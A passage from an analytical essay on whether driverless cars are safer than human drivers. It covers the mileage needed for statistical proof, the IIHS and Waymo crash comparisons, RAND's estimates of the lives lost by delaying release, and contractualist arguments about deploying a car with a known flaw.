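Proving a 20 percent improvement takes far longer. Over n miles people would cause rn deaths, and a fleet that really was 20 percent safer would cause 0.8rn on average. The gap is 0.2rn, but chance makes the fleet's own count vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.8rn). A gap of 1.645 standard deviations gives 95 percent confidence and takes about 5 billion miles. Even then, the fleet would have only an even chance of passing, because half the time its count would come out above average. To give it an 80 percent chance, the gap must be about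 2.49 standard deviations:

0.2rn = 2.49 × √(0.8rn)

n ≈ 11 billion miles

The same 100 cars would need more than 500 years. Showing that a fleet is 10 percent safer than people would take about 51 billion miles. Americans drive 3.3 trillion miles a year, so a fleet with 2 percent of the traffic could cover that distance in less than a year, but no maker could do so before release. In an abstract that Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well.

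Large improvements are easier to demonstrate. A fleet 80 percent safer than people would have a 55 percent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, against 5 percent for a fleet that only matched them. Testing is also quicker when it counts minor crashes, because they are so common. Goodall calculates that 222,400 miles without any crash would be enough to show that a machine matches the model driver. But a low rate of minor crashes may not predict a low rate of deaths.

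Software updates complicate all these calculations, which assume that the fleet's death rate stays constant. If each update restarts the count, a fleet driving five million miles a week would have to keep one version unchanged for more than a year to reach 275 million miles. If the maker instead combines the miles from all versions, the old software's good record can hide a fault in the new.

The assumption that deaths are independent is also doubtful. Koopman and Widen point out that a power cut affecting traffic signals, or an overloaded mobile network, could disrupt hundreds of cars at once. A fleet may go a long time without a death only because no such event has happened yet.

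### The independent study of July 2026

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways, which the driverless cars did not then use.

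The researchers spent most of their effort making the crash counts comparable. For most of that period, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. But when people drive, over half of all crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. The researchers reduced 1,692 records from several companies to 977 separate incidents, then to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation in control. They read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo car without a driver.

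This judgement about which crashes to exclude reverses the result. Before the exclusions, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06. After them, the cars had 1.28 per million, 68 percent below the human rate (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. But they would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 crashes for Waymo to be no better than people, and they counted every "maybe" against the company.

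Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers. Results for smaller groups in the data are less reliable. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher, based on three crashes.

Nobody died in a crash involving one of the driverless cars. At the human rate for the same places and years, about 1.1 fatal crashes would have been expected. A fleet with that same rate would have had a one-in-three chance of recording none, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

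The study's main result applies only to Waymo. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 comparable crashes without a driver but did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Scanlon and colleagues knew of no company except Waymo that had released such data by the end of 2025. DSHR (2026), a technology blog, quotes a report by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 incidents in about their first eight months and crashed four times as often as people, despite having safety monitors. Without published mileage and a similar review of each incident, that ratio is much less certain than Waymo's.

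### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo's own count covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the four cities plus Atlanta, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of streets.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
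| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are approximate and calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges come from an exact Poisson calculation, a standard method for rare events, and don't include uncertainty in the human rate. That rate is especially uncertain for injuries, where Waymo has to adjust for unreported crashes.

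The improvement extends to people outside the car. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. These figures matter because a machine can reduce total deaths while shifting risk from one group to another, as in Goodall's example of a machine that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

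The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, against an expected 169, and they make up almost half of its injury crashes. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was usually the one in front. Waymo counts a crash if another vehicle hits its stopped car, but not if two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, because police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact. Its figures could therefore understate the danger from unexpected stops.

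Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can make any robotaxi fleet look much worse than it is. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Compared with the 1.9 figure, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear to crash about 1.8 times as often.

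Careful researchers can reach very different human baselines. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.28 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo multiplies the police-reported figure by about 1.47 to allow for unreported crashes, which explains nearly all of the smaller differences in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Most of the remaining gap in San Francisco probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used the county and gave more weight to the dense districts its cars serve. Waymo's baseline therefore better matches where its cars drive. Measured against Teoh and colleagues' baseline, with the same correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's 90 percent reduction in San Francisco would shrink to about 64 percent.

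Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not publish deaths separately. It groups fatal crashes with those that caused serious injury, and no more than about three crashes in that group were fatal. (Waymo classes a case as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time.) At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet driving the same distance would be expected to have about six fatal crashes, and would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven far enough to show a difference in deaths.

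Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat the human mistakes that led to those deaths, but the test cannot reveal new mistakes that only a machine would make.

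### Koopman's objections and Waymo's replies

Koopman calls Waymo's claims overstated and expects it will be years before anyone knows how robotaxis affect total harm at scale. His 2026 objections include changing software, the role of remote staff, empty cars and weak human baselines.

Waymo replies that splitting its record by software version would leave too little data, and that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' versions of a safety feature. It also says that recent miles dominate its total, which is correct, since about 80 percent date from 2025 or later. But the pooled record is weak evidence about any single update. At one serious crash per 90 million miles, an update that doubled the rate would cause only one extra serious crash in the next 90 million. Waymo relies on pre-release tests for new versions, and the crash record can show only afterwards whether those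 tests have worked well so far.

Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations. Waymo says the staff give advice while the car still drives itself, and cites an independent audit of the programme. The crash record covers the cars and staff together, so how much the staff contribute makes little difference to the comparison with human drivers. It would matter if Waymo later assigned many more cars to each employee, because the old record would then describe a different system.

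Empty cars bias the injury figures. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars had nobody inside, and 81 percent of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when the car was occupied. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and crashes in which they deployed fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes.

Waymo's cars also add traffic when they drive around empty. Waymo argues that the extra driving could cancel the safety benefit only if total mileage rose by more than 80 percent. This understates its case, because with 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced. The argument fails for trips that people would otherwise have made by bus or not at all, since these replace no miles driven by people in cars.

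Waymo argues that the average driver is the right baseline for measuring a change from the status quo. A lower baseline would not reverse its result. If the expected 58 serious crashes were cut by a third, to allow for Goodall's model driver, and then by a fifth for newer cars, 31 would remain, still ten times Waymo's count. This adjustment is rough because both reductions come from less serious events, but the baseline would have to be more than six times too high before chance could explain Waymo's advantage in serious crashes. Human data from the pandemic are another possible weakness, but Teoh and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis without 2021.

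This record may not hold in new cities or with a larger fleet. Koopman argues in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that a fleet of 1,000 cars will often meet new situations that people can muddle through but a computer driver may not be trained to handle. Crash rates also omit dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. For example, Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, mentions reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, which crash rates would include only if a car hit someone.

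### Judging a single crash

Koopman expects society to compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time, even if a utilitarian would prefer to compare totals. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, opened an inquiry. A fleet's average record does not show whether a good driver would have hit that child.

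A simulated attentive driver such as NIEON offers one way to find out, but the answer depends on when the simulation begins. In an invented case, a child runs out from behind a parked car, 12 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 25 miles per hour, and every driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Time before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
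| Computer | 25 mph | 0.3 seconds | Hits the child at about 4 mph |
| Attentive person | 25 mph | 1 second | Hits the child at about 24 mph |
| Attentive person who had slowed down | 15 mph | 1 second | Stops about 2 metres short |

A simulation that begins when the child appears has to assume the human driver was going as fast as the computer, and the computer then does far better. But a careful person might have slowed down on entering the school zone and avoided hitting the child altogether, so the result could change if the simulation began there. A court or regulator applying Britain's "careful and competent" standard would presumably have to consider how the car approached as well as how it reacted.

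The two starting points also lead to different engineering conclusions. A maker that examined only the last second would find that its software had outperformed a person. If it examined the approach and found that the software regularly drove too fast past parked cars near schools, a design standard would require it to fix that known flaw, even though the computer reacts faster than any human driver.

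## RAND's estimates of the cost of waiting

While a regulator keeps automated cars off the road until they are much safer, people keep driving. In *The Enemy of Good* (November 2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves estimated how many deaths that choice could cause. They compared three rules for American roads, which admit the cars once they are 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. In terms of the net-benefit threshold, k is 0.9, 0.25 or 0.1 respectively.

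### How the model counts deaths

At the core of the model, the deaths in any year equal the miles driven multiplied by an average of the human and machine death rates, weighted by how much of the driving each does:

D = M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told Congress that 35,092 people died on American roads in 2015, or 1.12 per 100 million miles. If automated cars with 10 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers had done a quarter of that year's driving, deaths would have fallen by 2.5 percent, or about 880.

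*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model in which the user sets how fast travel would grow without automated cars and how much safer ordinary cars will become. The user also sets when automated cars arrive, how far they spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and how far cars already on the road can receive later improvements ("upgradeability"). The model then calculates each year's deaths with and without automated cars, and the difference is the number of lives saved.

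Extra travel matters most when the safety margin is small. A car that is 10 percent safer per mile increases total deaths if it adds more than 11 percent to the miles it replaces. Koopman expects cheaper travel to increase driving, and warns that total deaths could rise even if the cars are moderately safer than people. Kalra testified that older and disabled people would be among those who gain mobility. Some of the extra travel would therefore be valuable, but the model includes only the harm.

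### 1.1 million lives or 580,000

Kalra and Groves ran the model for 500 futures. According to RAND, early release saved more lives than waiting in most of them in the short term and in all of them in the long term. RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. The long-term difference exceeded half a million lives in many cases, according to the report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

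RAND published two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10 percent better than people | About 90 percent better |
| About 90 percent safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Automated cars do 80 percent of driving by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

One assumption in the comparison favors waiting, namely that buyers will trust the nearly perfect cars more, so these cars will reach 80 percent of travel in 30 years instead of 40.

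A policy that wins in all 500 futures could still lose in reality if the true future has some feature that all 500 leave out. Kalra and Groves did not try to predict how fast the cars would spread or improve, and they did not assign a probability to each future.

RAND disclosed that when the report came out, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, an automated-vehicle company he had co-founded, and that he had previously been an engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND stated that neither he nor those companies influenced the work, which it funded from donations and its own income. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so this family tie to the industry is mainly a reason to look closely at the assumptions.

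### Delay and the speed of adoption

A simplified version of the model shows which assumptions matter. Suppose that without automated cars, 35,000 people would die on American roads every year until 2070. The cars' share of travel rises in a straight line to 80 percent and then stays there. If they arrive in 2040 and take 30 years to reach that level, their share over the period averages 40 percent, and at 90 percent safer they save

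35,000 × 30 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 378,000 lives

The same method gives 735,000 for release in 2020, if safety also improves in a straight line. Both totals are about a third below RAND's, presumably because RAND's scenarios include growth in travel, but their ratio is the same as RAND's, 1.9 to 1.

| Release | Safer than people by | Years to reach 80 percent of travel | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
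| 2020 | 10 percent, rising to 90 by 2035 | 40 | 735,000 |
| 2040 | 90 percent | 30 | 378,000 |
| 2040 | 90 percent | 10 | 630,000 |
| 2020 | 10 percent, with no improvement | 40 | 84,000 |
| 2020 | 10 percent, rising to 90 by 2025 | 40 | 754,000 |
| 2025 | 90 percent | 30 | 756,000 |
| 2025 | 90 percent | 40 | 630,000 |

Under RAND's assumptions, early release saves 357,000 more lives than waiting, but only 105,000 of these are saved before 2040. The other 252,000 are saved later, when the cars are equally safe under both policies, because the cars released early have had 20 years to spread and already do 40 percent of the driving. Even if buyers adopted the 2040 cars in 10 years instead of 30, waiting would save 105,000 fewer lives than early release. Adoption would have to take less than two years to close the gap.

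A delay therefore does the most harm at the end of the period. In the first year after a 2020 release, the cars save only about 47 people because they do so little driving. If starting a year later puts every subsequent stage back a year, the loss by 2070 equals a year's savings from the full fleet, which is 25,200 lives. If buyers quickly catch up, the loss could be close to 47 lives. Templeton thinks catching up is unlikely, though he admits that nobody has been able to test that expectation. He estimates in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* that a year's delay would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 more American deaths.

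The number of deaths caused by pausing to repair a known flaw depends on the same assumption. In the city with 100 road deaths a year, the machine took over all the driving at once, so a six-month delay lost six months of its full benefit. For a national fleet that spreads gradually, a six-month delay before release leads to about 10 more deaths if the fleet soon catches up and 12,600 if it never does. Kalra and Groves studied delays long enough for cars to become several times safer, so their totals are weak evidence against a short pause for a repair.

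### Learning on the road or in simulation

The case for early release also depends on the cars improving. If they stayed 10 percent safer than people, they would save 84,000 lives by 2070, less than a quarter of the number saved by waiting until 2040. They would have to become about 46 percent safer by 2035 for early release to save as many lives as waiting.

RAND expects wide use to bring this improvement because driving software learns from varied roads and weather, and small test fleets collect such experience slowly. Templeton adds that engineers may fix a mistake within hours, though they need days or weeks to release the fix safely. He says other companies can learn from the mistake if it was serious and public. He thinks makers should use simulators and test tracks wherever they can, but expects these methods to be less effective than real roads.

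The case for early release would be weaker if simulation and small test fleets worked better than that. If they could make the cars 90 percent safer by 2025, a strict regulator would have to wait only five years, and the two policies would save almost the same number of lives, 756,000 with the wait and 754,000 without it. This result also depends on buyers adopting the safer cars faster. If adoption took 40 years under both policies, waiting would save about 124,000 fewer lives. Kalra and Groves likewise found that, in the long term, waiting could at best save about as many lives as early release. They thought this would require rapid improvement without widespread deployment, which seemed implausible to them.

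### Release when nobody knows how safe the cars are

The model treats the cars' safety at release as a known number. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) consider the more realistic case in which the maker has only a very uncertain estimate. In their example, the maker collects 100 million miles of road data to build its simulations. A dangerous event that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in those data. There may be many such events, and together they could cause crashes much more often than once in 100 million miles.

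Koopman and Wagner would still allow release before the maker has proved the cars safe, because only large-scale driving can prove it. The maker must first test as much as is practicable and follow sound engineering practice, so that it can reasonably expect the cars to be safe enough. After release, it must investigate near misses as well as crashes and correct their causes before deaths accumulate. Koopman and Wagner reject setting low initial safety goals on the promise that later updates will fix the bugs. RAND's model has no such restriction, so a car with serious bugs and a fast repair schedule can do very well in it over 50 years.

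Kalra agreed that the measurement problem was unsolved, telling the San Francisco Chronicle, "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety" (Said, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, 2017). Said also notes that the model leaves out hacking, which could turn many cars into weapons at once.

In her testimony, Kalra suggested limiting the damage from a wrong estimate by starting with fewer cars than developers wanted and allowing more only after those had proved safe. Federal law then let a maker sell up to 2,500 cars a year under each safety-based exemption from vehicle standards, and developers wanted the limit raised to as many as 100,000. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, 2,500 cars would cover 125 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths. If the cars were twice as dangerous as human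 drivers, 2,500 of them would cause one or two additional deaths a year, and 100,000 would cause 56. The drawback of a small fleet is that evidence would build up slowly, since 2,500 cars would need more than two years without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers.

### If early deaths cause a backlash

The model has no input for public anger, although a user could simulate its effect by slowing the cars' spread. Groves told Said that if early deaths surprised the public, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) similarly warns of a "Winter of autonomous vehicles", in which progress stops for many years because society will not tolerate deaths caused by machines.

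In one scenario, the cars arrive in 2020, a crash in 2025 leads to a 20-year ban, and the cars return in 2045, 90 percent safer and spreading as fast as RAND's late cars. In the simplified model, they save about 265,000 lives by 2070, which is 470,000 fewer than early release without a ban and 113,000 fewer than waiting until 2040. But if waiting carried no risk of a ban, early release would still save more lives on average unless it had more than a 76 percent chance of leading to such a ban.

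A shorter delay is much easier to justify. Delaying the whole timetable by five years leads to 126,000 more deaths, so it would be worthwhile if it removed a 27 percent chance of the 20-year ban.

Kalra and Groves favoured a compromise between allowing cars that are just better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones. "The right answer is probably somewhere in between," Kalra said in RAND's article. The report, as quoted by Canadian Underwriter, concludes that a "middle ground" may save the most lives. That conclusion depends on a judgement about how the public will react, not on the 500 futures, in which the 10 percent rule always saved more lives in the long term. Kalra and Groves didn't estimate how likely a backlash was or how much a higher threshold would reduce the risk.

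A backlash might also be gradual. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) presents a model in which automated cars lose market share as their crash losses rise. With fewer of them on the road, there are fewer crashes, so their share stabilizes. The more the public worries about crashes, the smaller that share is and the more the maker must spend on precautions to regain it. A maker that expects this reaction has a commercial reason to make its cars safer than a lenient law requires.

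So far, the reaction to crashes has mostly hurt individual companies. Templeton recounts that Uber had to shut down its test programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Several deaths in Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance feature seemed to have no effect on Tesla's sales, and Waymo kept expanding after Cruise stopped driverless operation. These cases make a 20-year industry-wide ban look less likely than it did in 2017. They are weaker evidence about how people would react if a driverless car killed a child, which Templeton regards as close to the worst case.

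### Risk now for benefits later

Adding up lives over 50 years lets a life saved in 2060 offset a death in 2021, although these are different people and nobody asked the one who died to take the risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) raises this objection to road testing, which puts pedestrians and other drivers in danger so that a company can collect data. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) proposes that the risk people bear should depend on how vulnerable they are and whether they chose it or consented to it. The buyer of an early automated car has made a choice, unlike a pedestrian in front of it.

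If the cars are 10 percent safer from the first day, today's road users also benefit on average, so the objection applies mainly to those whose own risk rises. Koopman imagines robotaxis that pose no danger to their affluent passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. Total deaths fall even though more pedestrians die. RAND's formula cannot represent this shift in risk because it uses a single death rate for self-driving cars.

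The conflict is sharpest if the cars are worse than people at first, because the model can favor releasing them even then. Suppose cars that are 20 percent more dangerous than people arrive in 2020 and become 90 percent safer by 2035. They cause about 170 extra deaths in the just under three years before they become safer than human drivers. By 2070 they have saved 727,000 lives, almost as many as cars that start out 10 percent safer. If the regulator delayed release by three years and the whole timetable slipped, about 76,000 lives would be lost, so someone who cares only about total deaths would release the cars in 2020.

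Templeton applies this reasoning to an extreme case that he doesn't recommend, a car 80 times as dangerous as a human driver. It would kill about 100 people in 100 million miles of testing, while a mature fleet that drove a trillion miles a year would save about 10,500 people annually. He calls for "aggressive development with reasonable prudence", in which makers use safety drivers and test tracks wherever these reduce risk without slowing progress. Kalra also told Congress that some policymakers might accept cars less safe than the average driver if early use improved them quickly.

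Templeton replies to the objection that caution needs a justification, just as risk does. Waiting exposes people to drunk and distracted drivers, whose victims did not consent either. This reply is strong when addressed to a regulator, who is responsible for the safety of both groups, but weaker as a defence of a maker, whose own product would kill the 170 people. It also depends on automated cars eventually becoming safer than people. Templeton concedes that if they never did, the early victims would have died for nothing.

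Kalra compares early self-driving cars to teenage drivers, who endanger others while they gain experience. She notes that the law restricts teenagers through minimum ages and learner's permits, so the comparison supports limited release more than general release.

### The 2017 assumptions and the record to 2026

In RAND's early scenario, consumers were buying automated cars in 2020, but companies introduced them as robotaxis instead. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo served the public in 10 American cities by early 2026, and that Baidu's Apollo Go operated in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research group, expects that people may be able to buy fully driverless cars in some places by the late 2020s, though the cars would be expensive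 and limited in performance. It expects most of the safety gains to come much later.

Adoption has been far slower than either scenario would suggest six years after release. Waymo's cars drove roughly 145 million miles a year without a human driver between January 2025 and June 2026, or about one in every 23,000 miles driven in the United States. The simplified model puts the share in 2026 at 12 percent, nearly 3,000 times as high. New products usually spread slowly at first, so a straight line overstates adoption in the early years, but that doesn't explain a gap this large.

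Safety has improved much faster. Waymo had already passed the 75 percent threshold by the end of 2024, judging by the 81 percent reduction in injury crashes in the insurance institute's study. Rapid improvement without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible, has therefore happened, at least on the city streets in that study. The record doesn't yet show the same improvement in deaths. The death rate for human drivers has meanwhile risen from one per 89 million miles in 2015 to one per 74 million, the figure Koopman and Widen gave in 2024.

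This record weakens the claim that makers must sell mediocre cars widely to produce good ones. It doesn't support keeping cars off public roads until they are nearly perfect, because Waymo gained much of its experience there. A 75 percent rule would have needed an exception for small fleets, like the lower threshold for pilot projects that Kalra proposed to Congress.

Most of the benefit in RAND's totals still depends on the growth of self-driving fleets. At the 2015 rate, human drivers would cause one or two deaths over 145 million miles, so Waymo's fleet can hardly be saving more than one or two lives a year. If the whole fleet stopped for six months while engineers repaired a known flaw, probably about one more person would die as a direct result. The indirect toll could be much larger if the pause slowed the fleet's expansion. But expansion also depends on the price of the cars and on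 the law. CBS News reported in February 2026 that about half the states had their own differing rules while Congress was still considering national ones.

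## The case for refusing to deploy a known flaw

RAND's totals treat all road deaths alike, whatever caused them. Supporters of the design standard think that people killed by a flaw the maker knew about have a complaint that other victims lack. Four premises lead to their conclusion:

1. The maker knows that its machine has a dangerous flaw.
2. The maker could remove the flaw at reasonable cost.
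3. The people the flaw endangers have not consented to the risk.
4. Benefits to other people do not cancel the claim of those in danger.

If all four are true, the maker wrongs the people in danger by releasing the machine, even if it saves lives overall.

### Taking apart the school-crossing case

Koopman imagines a fleet of self-driving cars that cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but whose only victims are children on school crossings. The example makes this conclusion look obvious. Koopman expects the children's deaths to dominate the headlines, however many lives the fleet saves.

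His example combines several features that people might object to. The maker must know about the flaw, because it causes 27 identical deaths a day. The deaths all fall on one group, which is worse off than before, since only 7,522 American pedestrians of all ages died in 2022. The cars also break the law by speeding and running red lights. Other versions of the case, each with 10,000 deaths, separate these features.

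| Version | Known, removable flaw | One group worse off | Cars break the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman's original | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Victims are as varied as today, and the crashes have no common cause | No | No | No |
| Victims are as varied as today, and engineers have traced every crash to one braking fault | Yes | No | No |
| Children learn that the cars always brake, and run out too late for any car to stop | No | Yes | No |
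| Victims are as varied as today, and the cars run red lights for reasons nobody can find | No | No | Yes |

The version with varied victims and no common cause is clearly a success, since every group of road users is three-quarters safer. Adding the braking fault changes only what we know. Most people would want the maker to repair it quickly, but few would bring back human drivers, and 40,000 deaths a year, while the engineers worked. Much of the horror of Koopman's original must therefore come from something other than the known flaw.

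Children who run into the road too late for a car to stop can still complain that they are dying so that others can travel more safely, even though nobody has designed the cars badly. Their complaint is that risk has been transferred to them, and it does not depend on what the maker knows.

Koopman and Widen offer a hypothetical case that isolates law-breaking better than the unexplained red lights do. Pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, to about 750 a year, but every remaining death involves an automated car rolling through a stop sign. Pedestrians are much safer as a group, yet the deaths still seem inexcusable. One reason is that the traffic code already requires cars to stop at stop signs, so the maker can recognize the flaw without investigating a crash. They add that a company that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it instead of ignoring it.

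### What the maker's knowledge changes

A maker whose cars have no known flaws still knows that they will kill people. In the city with 100 road deaths a year, the repaired cars kill 50, and their maker can predict those deaths about as well as the ten a year from the flaw. Fried (2015) makes a similar point in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* about a vaccine that kills one person in a million. If doctors give it to ten million people, the same act can be described as imposing a tiny risk on each person or as causing ten expected deaths.

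The difference is that the maker knows how to prevent the ten deaths but not the other 50. The first premise is therefore persuasive mainly because of the second. If the maker understood a danger perfectly but could not prevent it, as when a parked lorry hides a child from every sensor, the victims would have a much weaker complaint.

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that resembles deploying a system with a known flaw. A villager knows that a mine lies somewhere in a field where 100 labourers are about to work. Only she can operate the device that can find it, but she will catch pneumonia if she goes out in the bad weather. If she stays in bed, one labourer will suffer an injury ten times as bad as her illness. Most people think she should remove the mine, even though she cannot tell which labourer she would protect.

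A net-benefit calculation gives the same answer, since the injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. For the two tests to give different answers, suppose the villager cannot go out for a week, and two people will starve if everyone stays out of the field until then. She should still remove the mine as soon as she can, but it is much harder to argue that everyone must stay out until she does. Likewise, the maker of a flawed machine may have a duty to repair it without having a duty to keep it off the road until it is repaired, and the original case supports only the duty to repair.

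### Consent to human and automated driving

Pedestrians have not agreed to the danger from automated cars. Menon and Alexander reply in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, as Templeton does, that nobody has explicitly consented to the danger from human drivers either. The lack of consent therefore counts against waiting as well as against deployment, since either way the city will have to justify the deaths of some people who did not agree to the danger.

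Deploying a known flaw is harder to defend if the maker keeps it secret. Menon and Alexander think companies should tell the public if a design favours passengers over pedestrians, because people cannot give informed consent to a risk they don't know about. If a maker knows that its cars sometimes fail to detect people at a certain kind of crossing and says nothing, it prevents those people from choosing another route. Publishing the flaw would help some adults, but it would not help small children.

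Menon and Alexander also note that the company makes the driving decisions without facing the danger. A reckless human driver usually risks his own life too.

### Whether lives saved can offset a death

The fourth premise is the most controversial. Koopman and Widen defend it by arguing that, legally, saving 1,000 lives does not excuse one homicide. Similarly, 40 years of perfect driving do not excuse a drunk driver who runs a red light and causes a crash. A good record may reduce the penalty, but guilt depends on the facts of the case. They would hold a computer driver to the same rule even if it had halved the death rate.

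The comparison works well once a repair exists. A rescuer could have saved the 1,000 people without killing anyone, and a maker with a finished repair can likewise save lives without leaving the flaw in its cars, so the lives saved do not excuse leaving it there.

While the engineers are still working on a fix, the maker cannot provide the benefit without the flaw. It is then more like a surgeon whose operation saves most patients and kills a few. People don't accuse a careful surgeon of using the successes to justify the deaths, because each patient had a better chance with the operation than without it. Unlike the surgeon's patients, however, the city's residents do not consent to the risk. The comparison also fails if the flaw endangers people who gain nothing from the machine.

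Whether a maker may release a car is also a separate question from what it owes after a crash. A company could be right to deploy and still owe damages to everyone its cars injured. Fried separates these questions and discusses only whether the risky act is permissible. The German ethics commission drew a related distinction. It used total harm as a test for licensing but rejected weighing one life against another in a single unavoidable crash, though it allowed that reducing the number of innocent victims in such a crash might sometimes be justifiable.

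### Justifying a risk to each person

The main philosophical support for the fourth premise is contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his theory, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on the basis of how it affects them personally, which means that many small complaints cannot together outweigh one serious complaint.

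In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under live transmission wires and in severe pain. Rescuers can interrupt a World Cup broadcast for twenty minutes to free him now, or wait an hour until the match is over. Scanlon thinks they must free him now, however many people are watching.

Road safety differs from this example because some people die from the known flaw and others die from the delay. If we compare one victim of the flaw with one victim of the delay, neither has the stronger complaint. Contractualism explains why convenience cannot justify the deaths from the flaw, but it does not so easily explain why saving other lives cannot justify them.

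Contractualists also disagree about when people should object. In the ex post version, which Scanlon originally held, people object based on what actually happens to them. Almost every useful activity eventually kills someone, and under this version that person could veto it. Fried calls the result "moral gridlock", a term borrowed from the economist and philosopher John Broome. In the city, this version would rule out the flawed machine, the repaired machine and human drivers.

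Scanlon avoids this result by allowing risky projects if the people who run them take adequate precautions. Builders may put up transmission towers, for example, even though some consenting workers will probably be hurt as badly as Jones. This requirement of adequate precautions is the best philosophical support for the design standard. Someone killed by an AI system can object that the maker's precautions were inadequate if engineers had traced the fault and could have repaired it, but not if the death resulted from a limit that no engineer could remove.

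But somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. Fried suspects that many contractualist principles are "aggregation by a different name", meaning they add up harms and benefits after all. If the maker must consider how many people would die during a delay, the decision again depends on totals. If the maker may ignore those deaths, contractualists have to explain why they don't matter.

### When everyone's own risk falls

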